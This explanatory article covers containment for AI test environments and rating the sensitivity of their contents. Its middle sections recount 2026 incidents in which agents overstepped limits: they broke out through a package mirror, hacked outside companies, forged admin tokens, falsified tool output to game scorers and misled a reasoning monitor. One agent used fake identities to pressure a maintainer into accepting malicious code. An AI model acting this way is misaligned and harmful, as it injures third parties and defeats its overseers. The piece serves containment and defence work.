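# Matching containment strength to the sensitivity of guarded resources in AI test environments

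## What is an AI test environment, and what has to be contained?

An AI test environment is the set of machines, files, services and network connections that a tester makes available to an AI agent during an evaluation or training run. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Because the agent writes and executes its own code, testers run that code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the environment, and usually add further restrictions around it. Containment means all the measures, including these, that keep the agent's actions and what it can learn within the environment its testers intended.

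A test environment may hold passwords, private data, unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the answers to the test. It may also have a route to systems that belong to others. A guarded resource is anything whose theft, alteration or misuse would do harm, and its sensitivity is the amount of harm. Strong isolation costs money, slows some experiments and rules out others, so testers have to decide how much isolation a given agent and set of resources need.

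### One run, from prompt to score

In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must break into something and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* is a set of 78 such tasks from picoCTF, a hacking contest for students. It runs on Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

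A run starts when Inspect, on the tester's computer, reads a record with the prompt, the challenge files and the correct flag. Inspect then creates a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the computer's kernel (the core of its operating system), and makes the challenge files available there. The prompt for one task describes the flag's format and a file the model can read, unpackme.flag.py, in which the flag is hidden. Inspect sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers and has no direct connection to the container.

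The model replies with a request to run a shell command or some Python, such as one to list the directory or print the file. Inspect runs it in the container and adds the output to the conversation, and the model sends its next request. This continues until the model submits the right flag, submits three wrong ones or uses up 50 messages. Inspect then records the result and removes the container. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, Inspect creates a sandbox at the start of each task and cleans it up at the end.

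Inspect Evals uses 78 of the 100 InterCode tasks. It leaves out the other 22 because they need the internet, so a sealed sandbox cannot test them. The score is the share of tasks solved. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 73 of the 78 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 70. Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 solved 24 of 81 in the original tests, which used a slightly different selection.

Harder tests add machines. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect manual, shows a set-up with a second container named "victim" that can hold the flag file. Big laboratories also add shared services. OpenAI, in its technical report on a July 2026 break-out from its own tests, describes containers with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. An internal package mirror, a server with copies of public software, spared the containers from contacting the internet themselves. Most set-ups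 have roughly these parts:

| Part | Role in a run | What an agent might gain from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Produces text and requests to use tools | Its own weights, if they are within reach |
| Harness | Calls the model, passes commands in, records results | Keys for the model, answer keys, a freer network connection |
| Sandbox | Executes the agent's commands | Task files and any secrets left among them |
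| Host | Runs the sandbox, often alongside others | Files and privileges that belong to other runs |
| Network | Connects the sandbox to other machines | Internal systems, or the internet |
| Supporting services | Supply packages, cached web pages and so on | Shared credentials and a way onward |

### Why the harness stays outside

In the InterCode run, Inspect is the harness, and it sits outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an August 2025 post, gives security as the first reason for this separation, because commands come from outside and nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect allowed and started it. The other reasons are practical, as testers can change permissions or move to a stronger sandbox without rebuilding the whole test.

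The security claim is a little too strong. Inspect starts the first command, but that command may be a script that launches a hundred more, and Inspect receives only what comes back. The separation mainly limits what an agent could steal. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, runs its tests on a system named Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that a trusted process outside the sandbox makes every call to the model, using a short-lived token. The sandbox has no address for the server that relays the calls. It also has no key for the model, and Hawk rejects any configuration that includes one, so even an agent with complete control of its sandbox would not find a key there.

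The harness is then a more attractive target than the sandbox. It receives output from the sandbox, and UK AISI acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect's own code by that path. The harness also has wider access. Hawk, for example, leaves its trusted process with an open network connection because that process has to reach the model and install packages. UK AISI warns that blocking the container's network access does not restrict tools that run outside the container, such as web search. An agent in a disconnected container can therefore still reach the web if the tester gives it a search tool.

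Anthropic first tried the opposite arrangement in Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work. *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an early version in which the loop that calls the model ran alongside the agent's code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a tired user could lead to one. But any failure at start-up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop outside. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricted the code that the agent ran. Where the loop runs seems to matter less than where the code runs and where the keys are kept.

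### Tests with the filters off

Released models come with classifiers and other filters that block harmful hacking. Capability tests often run without them, because even a capable model would score low if a filter stopped it at the first step. OpenAI runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws, without its production classifiers to estimate the model's maximum capability. It uses such estimates to decide what safeguards the released version needs. Outside testers also remove these filters. For example, OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI disabled the classifiers on an OpenAI model for a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

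This makes containment more important. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what went wrong in the three incidents. The tested models still had their safety training, so containment was not quite the only protection left.

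Training and filters, though, only make unwanted actions less likely. Anthropic estimates that the automatic review in its coding product catches about 83% of overeager actions before they execute. Running a test without that review gives up a lot of protection, but even with it, about one in six such actions gets through. Removing the network connection, by contrast, limits what the agent can do and not just what it tends to do.

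### Two directions of harm, three causes

An agent can cause harm by gaining access to something the test environment holds, such as an answer key, a password left there by mistake or the host itself. In an example from UK AISI, a sandbox has write access to a folder on the host, so the agent could change the configuration of later runs and give them more privileges than intended. Inspect blocks such access unless a tester explicitly allows it.

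Agents can also harm people outside the environment who have no part in the test. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, but the agents still broke into the systems of three outside organisations. A list of what the environment contained would not have shown that risk. Some components are both assets to protect and possible ways out. OpenAI's package mirror, for example, was an internal asset that became the main way for the company's agents to reach the internet.

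UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes that partly follow this division: which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the network lets through. The axes overlap in practice, because an agent that takes over a host may inherit the host's network connection.

Some harm is accidental, such as when an agent deletes the wrong files or a tester leaves a connection open. In August 2025, UK AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary current concern. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents circumvented their isolation to solve the tasks they had been set. This was not an accident in the same sense, because the agents were pursuing their goal by means that nobody had sanctioned.

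Anthropic has seen milder versions of this. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a job, searched a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily reduce risk.

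The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in what the agent reads. The agent can mistake text in a repository file or web page for part of its orders. The instructions can even arrive through an honest user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a routine-looking prompt with a buried request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier had little to catch because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, through a block on outgoing traffic and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

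That is a strong argument for containment in general, because a credential that never enters the sandbox is safe from all three causes. The causes still matter for judging how likely a failure is and deciding what else to fix, since clearer instructions may prevent an honest mistake but do nothing against an attacker.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and worries that the program will pass the data to the program's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data. It could write the data to a file its owner can find, encode it in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the signal from the machine's performance. Lampson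 called this last kind of path, which nobody designed for communication, a covert channel.

Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His transitivity rule instead requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined too. This rule applies to a package mirror that a sandbox can reach. Because closing covert channels could take a lot of resources, Lampson also suggested a less demanding option for customers who could tolerate some leakage, which was to limit how much information the channels can carry. This option already includes the idea that protection might depend on what the customer stands to lose.

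Four decades later, the concern had shifted from the program's owner to the program. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, argued that testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, might itself be unsafe, because the system could have reason to tamper with the test or copy itself elsewhere. Their fuller treatment, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), presented containment as a tool for testing such systems while other safety methods matured, not as a lasting solution. It argued that physically disconnecting a system from the internet was not enough, because this protects neither the integrity of the test nor the monitoring. It also called for several dissimilar layers of containment, because every major sandboxing product the three researchers examined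 had had critical flaws within the previous two years.

Babcock and colleagues distinguished three levels of containment:

- Light containment is cheap and convenient, and includes firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes.
- Medium containment adds modest costs, for example through live outside supervision or by keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
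- Heavy containment should hold against a superintelligence, at a severe cost in usefulness. One version limits the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers.

The levels depend on how powerful the AI is and how much burden researchers will accept. They hardly depend on the value of the particular things at risk, presumably because an escaped superintelligence would threaten everything at once. The guidelines also use "sensitive information" in an unusual sense that includes anything that might help the AI escape, such as security manuals and books on psychology. Babcock and colleagues thought this information could be kept from the AI because researchers control everything it learns from. That assumption fits today's language models poorly, since they have learned much of this material before a test begins. Details of the particular test environment are easier to withhold.

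### The principle in question

Current practice again follows the principle that protection should rise with the value of what it guards. UK AISI holds that a sandbox needs to be more secure as the model grows more capable and the stakes of the evaluation rise, and it has senior owners and technical leads decide case by case how to apply this. Anthropic gives similar advice to users of its coding agent, noting that a developer on a laptop has different requirements from a company that processes customer data.

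Not everyone sets containment in proportion to the stakes. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two settings in Hawk, strict and standard, and recommends strict for any evaluation that can run under it and standard for the rest. A tester chooses by checking whether the task still works under strict isolation, and need not first judge how valuable anything is. The two approaches can differ when an environment contains nothing valuable and its task would run under strict isolation. METR's rule still calls for strict, while the principle of proportion may permit something weaker, depending on whether "stakes" includes other people's systems that can be reached over the network.

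## What went wrong when test environments failed in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI attacked or broke into computer systems unrelated to the tests. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that the test environment depended on. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that the testers believed was closed, and UK AISI's agents used one that the testers had opened on purpose.

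### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must produce a working attack on it, with a flag as proof. The sandboxes held little of obvious value except a credential for Artifactory, the internal package mirror, which runs on JFrog software. Until early July, many research runs shared that credential by design.

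The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but Artifactory could fetch packages from outside on their behalf.

OpenAI relied on its network boundary, which it controlled separately from the containers. OpenAI says that on 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but the outbound network controls still blocked it. The agent then got through using Artifactory, a service the controls allowed. Reaching a forbidden system through a permitted one is called transitive access.

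Artifactory contained several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the vendor and therefore unfixed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory also did not keep users' activity separate, so agents in supposedly separate sandboxes could see traces of each other. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving notes there, at first to ask for a missing file, and the notes grew into a message board.

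OpenAI had several chances to act before the intrusion:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around then, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory, and a security tool reported a scan of the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
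| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and rebuilt the server |
| 7 July | | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
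| 19–20 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which set off an alert | Stopped ExploitGym and connected its agents to the break-in |

The decision in June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend, because responders had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. In July OpenAI found that intruders had gained administrator control of a server. It rebuilt the server and put it back in the same position, and agents were on the internet again less than two days after it came online. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know what the message board was or why it mattered.

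Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from agents attacking its own infrastructure, not from the intrusion at Hugging Face. Nine days after the break-in began, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at another company.

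The agents had run code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these machines to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They took production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder. The agents also used other people's property, including a customer's sandbox at the cloud provider Modal that served as a relay.

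On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets from the service that stores credentials for OpenAI's own cloud systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

### Why OpenAI's agents went so far

Impossible tasks seem to explain much of what went wrong. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Training probably made matters worse. OpenAI found cases in which a model earned reward after probing infrastructure outside its task, and this probing became more common during one training run.

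OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, whose investigators analysed the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, gives a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate valid flags themselves. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, another company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

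METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents in the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

According to OpenAI's own chronology, impossible tasks, notes between agents and internet access through Artifactory had all appeared by the end of May. That is hard to reconcile with its description of the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of events.

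METR's account has limits too. Its three researchers had six days at OpenAI and could examine only the dates OpenAI set. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The two reports also disagree about whether falsified tool output reached the records. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified tool output in at least 96 of the transcripts it received, about 7%. These were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that agents meant to fool human readers. Still, the finding matters to anyone who expects to reconstruct an incident from transcripts, because some of the tool output in them may be false.

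### Anthropic and Irregular

Irregular, an outside firm that builds evaluations, made the environments in Anthropic's case as capture-the-flag tasks. They contained little besides fictional companies, but the agents could reach the whole internet. In one task, the agent's container had a direct connection. In another, the target machines had one, and the agent could route its traffic through them.

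Anthropic relied on the network being closed, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's prompts told each agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and they set no limits on where to look for the flag. The agents therefore had no barrier to break. The false statement about internet access probably made matters worse, because it gave the agents a reason to assume that a real company was part of the simulation.

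On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six runs. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and it reports that neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reported a fourth incident. The first search, which used an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

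The four incidents did different kinds of harm:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target machine in January. It then broke into a third party's system, harvested credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.
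- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after it recognised that the company was real.

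### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged these events to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The connection was open, the prompt was wrong, and the agents had arguably been reasonable to think that everything was simulated. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the newest model had stopped on its own.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind and now described two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also said it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

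The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package. When researchers added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays either way. Since correcting the model's false belief did not noticeably change its behaviour, that belief cannot explain much of the behaviour.

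A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Opus 4.7 instead identified the company as real but treated attacking it as permitted. Stronger evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate of contact from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

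The internal model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic rewrote the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, in every replay it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the harness blocked the command, so a working exit might well have prevented the January incident.

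Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. A message restating which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. Anthropic suspects that models treat what they have already done as a reason to carry on.

All of these are edited replays of a few transcripts, with AI graders classifying the results. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than any single percentage. It also examined the models' internal activations for signs that they knew better without saying so, but considers that evidence only weakly suggestive.

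Anthropic traces part of Mythos 5's behaviour to its decision to leave out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company left them out because they seemed to make the model lazy, and it now calls that decision a mistake. It could not find a single root cause.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened had the environments been isolated as intended, but it has changed its view of how much protection the model can provide once isolation has failed. Monitoring is not a sure substitute for isolation either, at least when the monitor reads the model's reasoning. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was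 removed.

### The UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that resemble an organisation's systems, and running seven models on them. The agents' goal was to obtain a piece of protected data inside the range. UK AISI deliberately gave them open internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do. The developers' cyber safeguards were off.

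Virtual machines separated the agents from UK AISI's other systems. That barrier held, and no agent tried to break it. The models' own training was the main protection for everyone else on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

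It later catalogued 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) recounts that after the intended methods failed, the agent wrongly concluded that an unrelated open-source project was part of the system it had to break into. It tried to add malicious code to the project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

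Another agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and used them. UK AISI's agents could communicate through a public website, without the design flaw in an internal service that OpenAI's agents had needed.

UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it started, by flagging data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. An agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have gone undetected for longer, because no one was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

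The investigation found no resulting real-world harm. UK AISI acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended more on alert people than on technical barriers. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

Misconfigured prompts contributed in a number of runs by leading the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. They can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

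In October, Anthropic and UK AISI published replays of the incident. Infobae reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack began to warn it that its actions could hurt real people, the chance that it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised that to only 5%. This persistence looks like a more extreme form of the momentum from the September assessment.

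Warnings were less effective in UK AISI's own replays. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. The two results may differ because of where the warning appears and how the model reads it. Either way, a warning is a poor last barrier between an agent and the public.

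### Other cases and a pending review

Meta and Google have confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. Its November report on how fast Anthropic's research is moving was separate from its work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* UK AISI also intends to have METR review its own case.

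### The three cases compared

In all three main cases, the agents left the sandbox over the network, through a service or connection they could reach from inside. Stronger isolation between the sandbox and its host would therefore have made little difference. Restricting such routes and checking that they are closed are separate problems with their own remedies.

Several of the incidents also involved blocked tasks. OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks that nobody had solved. Two of Anthropic's four incidents began after the target machine became unreachable, and a third began after a long, fruitless search for the flag. UK AISI's prompts sometimes implied that no permitted solution existed. Mythos 5's package may be an exception, because Anthropic thinks that publishing it may have been a plausible intended answer to the puzzle. Broken tasks usually interfere with measurement, and they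 also create a containment risk when the agent is capable.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment held | Test tasks and, until early July, a shared service credential | Fictional companies | A simulated network |
| Could reach | A shared package service | The internet, by mistake | The internet, by design |
| Barrier relied on | Network boundary | A closed network, as the prompt described it | Virtual machines for its own systems, model training for outsiders |
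| What gave way | The package service | Nothing, as the connection was already open | Model training |
| First noticed through | Hugging Face's own detection, then an alert at OpenAI | Review of old transcripts | Alert about unusual outgoing traffic |
| Delay | Nine days from the break-in to the link with OpenAI | About seven months for the oldest incident | Three days |
| Harm outside | Stolen credentials, data and code | Break-ins, stolen data, a deleted account | Attempted deception and sabotage, no resulting harm found |

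### What the numbers cannot show about frequency

These counts do not establish the probability that a capable agent will attack outsiders. Anthropic's July review found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed a seventh, and its total mixes many kinds of test and several generations of model. UK AISI found nine in 43 for Mythos 5, or about one in five, but that figure comes from one hard challenge with the internet open and some of the prompts faulty. OpenAI's 700 attackers can't be turned into a usable rate because they were not independent of each other. A single agent's discovery on the message board drew in hundreds.

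The cases also overlap. Mythos 5 appears in two of them, and all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments from the same partner. Much of the record comes from one unusually reckless model and one misunderstanding.

Simulations can hold conditions steady, but they are less realistic. Anthropic built capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and any model that concluded its environment was fake was correct. The drop between models is therefore probably more informative than the individual percentages.

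Which incidents become public also depends on which developers search for them. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed a break-out, and the two victims it first reached had noticed nothing. Without that search, their cases might have stayed unknown. The published incidents are therefore a minimum, and a lack of reports from a developer that has not searched is very weak evidence that it had no incidents. In a security update, METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, although Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

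## What makes an environment's contents sensitive, and how can the sensitivity be lowered?

The test environments that failed in 2026 held little that looked valuable, but OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package server through the shared credential that let them install software. The harm an agent can do with a resource depends on both the resource itself and what it gives access to, and testers can change both before a run begins.

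Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an agent can repair bugs in its payment software. The agent works in a container on a copy of the shop's code. To make the test easy to set up, the shop has also put five other things within its reach:

- a model API key, the credential with which the shop's software calls a paid language model
- a repository token, which lets the agent fetch code and upload its fixes
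- a cloud role, a set of permissions that the cloud provider grants automatically to anything running on the machine
- a copy of 50,000 customer records, so that the software has realistic data to process
- an answer key, in this case the hidden tests that decide whether a fix works

### What there is to guard

These five cover most of the usual kinds of guarded resource, but not all:

- Credentials. The host is often full of them. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* notes that a machine in its software operations division usually holds cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other computers and access to infrastructure that can affect live systems.
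- Personal and company data, including source code.
- Model weights. After the July break-out, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model responsible into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.
- Answer keys and graders. A stolen key spoils the test, and an altered grader produces false scores. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a taxonomy of threats, lists invalid evaluation evidence as a harm in its own right, alongside the theft of models and data.
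- Computing power, which an intruder can use to run up a bill or to launch further attacks.
- Shared services, such as package servers and build systems. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in the package server's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it, but an agent that can alter a shared service can alter what other teams run.
- Facts about the operator, such as employees' names, internal addresses and research plans.

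Locking up a file of answers achieves little if people can derive the answers from public material. In OpenAI's case, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), anyone could work out how to derive the correct flags from the benchmark's published code.

### Low, moderate or high

US federal agencies must rate their information using the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). The requirement doesn't cover classified information or national security systems. Companies can adopt the standard voluntarily.

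FIPS 199 asks how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (somebody discloses the information without authority), integrity (somebody alters or destroys it) or availability (the people who need it cannot get it). Each loss gets one of three ratings:

| Rating | Harm | What it might mean for the organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Limited | It works noticeably less well, or suffers a minor financial loss |
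| Moderate | Serious | It works much less well, suffers a significant loss, or people come to significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform a primary function, suffers a major loss, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries |

In the notation of the standard, the security category (SC) of the shop's customer records might be:

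SC customer records = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, low), (availability, low)}

Disclosure would harm customers. Alteration or loss would matter much less, because the shop still has the originals.

A system's rating for confidentiality, integrity or availability is the highest rating that any of its information has in that category. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data, rated high for integrity and availability, and routine office files, rated low in all three categories. The system therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because a breach could also reveal how the system itself works.

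FIPS 199 gives three separate ratings but doesn't combine them. A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), sets the system's overall level to the highest of the three. NIST chose this rule because the three kinds of loss depend on each other. For example, if the shop's repository token leaks, the first loss is of confidentiality, but someone may then use the token to tamper with the payment code, which is a loss of integrity.

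Rated one at a time, the shop's resources are all of low or moderate sensitivity, so the overall rating is moderate. A stolen API key would cost some money (low), and a stolen repository token would expose private code (moderate). The cloud role is low because the test uses it only to fetch some build files. The customer records are moderate, and so is the answer key, because a leak or a secret change would force the shop to write new tests.

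Under the highest-rating rule, removing one dangerous item does not lower the overall rating while another remains. The rating also leaves out likelihood, which NIST expects organisations to assess separately. *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of AI agents, combines impact and likelihood. It gives a highly likely event 3, 6 or 9 points for low, moderate or high impact. In its case study, which resembles the shop, a developer's agent has a model key, access to a live database and a workspace containing more credentials.

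FIPS 199 defines harm by its effect on the organisation and individuals. A tester who applies it mechanically could overlook harm to an unrelated company whose systems the agent can reach.

### What makes one credential worse to lose than another

Agents usually get unsafe credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a safer way for agents to log in, describes them as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A bearer secret works for whoever holds it. It is exportable if the agent can copy it and use it elsewhere, and ambient if any process in the environment can use it without approval.

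A credential's scope, the range of systems and actions it covers, can limit the damage even after a serious break-in. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents obtained a temporary credential belonging to a production machine. The agent could use it to read information about that machine and its own group of containers, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. By contrast, the shop's repository token, which belongs to a senior engineer, covers every repository the company owns.

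The token also allows writing. Leaking the payment code, which a read-only token makes possible, is bad enough, but write access is worse because it allows changes to how that code handles customers' money.

The token never expires, so a copy that leaks in March would still work in December. The shop could revoke it, but only after somebody noticed the leak. Revoking it would also break the engineer's other scripts, and that sort of inconvenience makes people hesitate. Sharing one token between runs has the same drawback, and it also means the logs cannot show which run made a request.

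The most sensitive contents are credentials that can create other credentials. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI recovered a signing key, the secret the package server uses to mark its tokens as genuine, and issued themselves a new administrator token. They did not need to keep a foothold on the server because they could make another token whenever they wanted one. Revoking individual tokens does not stop this, so the owner has to replace the signing key.

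*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) combines these properties in its definition of reusable authority. An agent has reusable authority over a system if it can cause more than one operation there, whether it holds the secret itself or something derived from the secret that the system accepts. The shop's repository token gives an agent a great deal of reusable authority, while a token that can upload one file once gives it none.

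### Following each credential to what it opens

The shop first has to find its credentials, which may be in odd places. An audit in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, found keys in start-up scripts, in project folders and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), developers using many agent frameworks are told to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. These are settings that a program can read, and usually so can an agent working alongside it.

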